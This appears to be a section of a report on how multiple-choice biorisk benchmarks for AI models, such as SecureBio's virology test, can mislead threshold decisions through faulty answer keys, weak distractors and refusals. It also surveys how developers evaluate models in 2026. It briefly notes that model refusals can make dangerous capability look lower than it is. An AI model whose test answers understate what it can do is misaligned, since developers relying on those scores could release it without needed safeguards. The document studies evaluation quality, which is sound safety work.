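SecureBio uses a multiple-response format, in which the test-taker has to select all the correct statements in a list. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary five-option item. Eliminating one obviously false statement still leaves 16 combinations. The test-taker also has to judge every statement instead of stopping at the first one that looks right.

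The format produces very low scores, even for experts. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Experts can score this low while judging most statements correctly. If an item has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert gets all five right only 22% of the time.

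The same arithmetic makes scores sensitive to small errors in the answer sheet. If the sheet is wrong on 3% of statements, 14% of five-statement items have at least one error, and a virologist who judged every statement correctly would score 86%. The experts' low average may partly come from reasonable disagreement with the question writers, but we can't tell how much from the total score.

Results from different versions are also hard to compare. SecureBio describes 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions and uses only the 107 that need no images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. OpenAI has used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the people tested averaged 40%, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A score of 35% would be well above the expert average on the SecureBio and Beam versions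 but below the human average on OpenAI's.

### How faulty items distort a threshold decision

On a leaderboard, a fault that lowers every model's score equally does little harm. It matters more in a safety test if a developer adds safeguards only when a model's score rises above a fixed threshold. Scores that are too low can then lead the developer to leave out safeguards the model needs, while scores that are too high can lead to unnecessary ones.

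In the invented example below, the developer wants to catch any model that knows at least half the answers to a four-option test. A model that knows exactly half and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest would score 62.5% on average, so the developer sets the threshold there.

| Share of answers the model knows | Problem with the test | Score without the problem | Score with it | Result |
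|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Two distractors in every item are implausible | 55% | 70% | False alarm |
| 55% | 10% of items have a wrong key | 66.3% | 60.8% | False reassurance |
| 55% | 20% of items have a second correct answer | 66.3% | 60.8% | False reassurance |
| 55% | Misconceptions cut success on unknown items to 10% | 66.3% | 59.5% | False reassurance |

(The third row assumes that a model that knows both correct answers picks one at random.)

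Implausible distractors give the most help to models that don't know the answer, because a model that knows it doesn't need to eliminate options. If the answer key also contains errors, which lower the scores of knowledgeable models most, the test brings the scores of dangerous and harmless models closer together. The average score can still look about right, which makes the problem easy to miss.

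Refusals also cause false reassurance, so Anthropic runs its virology tests on a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

False reassurance is more serious than a false alarm, because it leads a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. After a false alarm, a developer restricts a model that didn't need it, and some biologists find it less useful. This is a reason to check the keys of a safety test before improving its distractors. The difference doesn't justify leaving weak distractors in as a safety margin, though, because their effect varies from model to model and nobody can say how large the margin is.

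In tests of whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, the same faults have the opposite practical effect. Weak distractors make it look as if the model still has knowledge that was successfully removed, and wrong answer keys can hide a failed removal.

Setting the threshold from people's scores on the same items, as developers do with the virology test, removes some of the bias, because errors in the answer key lower the experts' scores too. Weak distractors still narrow the gap between experts and models, as they do between two models on a leaderboard.

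### The case for naive distractors

Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The mistakes these people make seem the obvious source of distractors for testing this. If most science graduates believe something false about a laboratory method and the model rejects it, the model could correct a mistake that would have held them back. Rejecting a distractor that an expert invented is not evidence of this, because perhaps nobody would have made that mistake.

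Naive distractors should also separate laypeople and models slightly better. If a layperson knows 5% of the answers and a model knows 40%, and both guess evenly among four options on the rest, they score about 29% and 55%, a gap of 26 points. If the distractors are so tempting that both get only 10% of the unknown items right, they score 14.5% and 46%, and the gap grows to 31.5 points.

The main objection is that a strong model may reject lay errors too easily. In the physics inventory described in the previous section, the models rarely chose the students' most common mistakes. A model trained on an introductory textbook might reject every lay error about virology and score 95%, yet be unable to help with laboratory work.

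A test whose wrong answers are all lay errors can show whether a model knows more than a layperson. It is less suitable when a developer takes a high score as a sign of dangerous expertise, because a textbook reader and a working virologist could get the same score, and the developer's decision usually depends on the difference between them. A person in difficulty would also need the model to notice a mistake unprompted, which is harder than rejecting it in a list.

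A sensible compromise is to collect errors from people with different levels of expertise, such as science graduates, biologists from other fields and practising virologists, and report the score on each set separately. Experts' low average score on the virology test suggests that specialists make plenty of mistakes to collect. SecureBio presumably already has the wrong answers those experts selected.

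Recruiting respondents would be harder than for an ordinary benchmark, because showing sensitive questions to hundreds of strangers is risky. Builders would need to vet and supervise respondents, or stick to harmless related topics, as WMDP does. They would also have to keep the collected answers private, because a list of common mistakes with corrections would help people who want to cause harm.

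### What developers use in 2026

Developers still use tests with fixed options, but leading developers no longer rely on them alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, lists the Virology Capabilities Test as one of three automated tests for the company's first threshold. The other two are open-ended tasks. Anthropic also had experts try to plan an attack with the model's help and rate how useful the model was.

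Anthropic considers a virology score notable if it reaches the expert average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. No plausible number of faulty items could explain a gap that large. The test is less reliable for comparing models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful.

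OpenAI went further by removing the options from 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols and making them short-answer questions, which its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes as harder and more realistic. Half of the 19 scientists who tried them scored 42% or less. OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* lists this version among its biology tests, alongside virology troubleshooting. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's newer model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio also added practical tasks and assessments by its own scientists.

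The old question is more or less settled for the strongest models. As a precaution, Anthropic treats several of its models as past the first threshold, and OpenAI applies its "High" biological risk category to all three GPT-5.6 models, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Wrong answers based on lay errors are of little use for assessing that. The multiple-choice format may be of little use too, since the experts' main complaints about Mythos 5.1 concerned weak original ideas and overconfident plans.

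Outsiders often can't check the multiple-choice results that developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with a list of details that a reader would need. For any single test, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report fully or partly covered at most 5 of 19 applicable items, and the Claude Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

Distractors still matter for weaker models, especially those that anyone can download, since developers can't add safeguards to them after release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open coding model from Meta, uses 82 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols and 101 text-only questions from the virology test. The model did about as well as human experts on the virology questions. With 101 questions and a score near 21%, the standard error is about four points, so four or five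 faulty items could determine whether such a model scores above or below the expert average.
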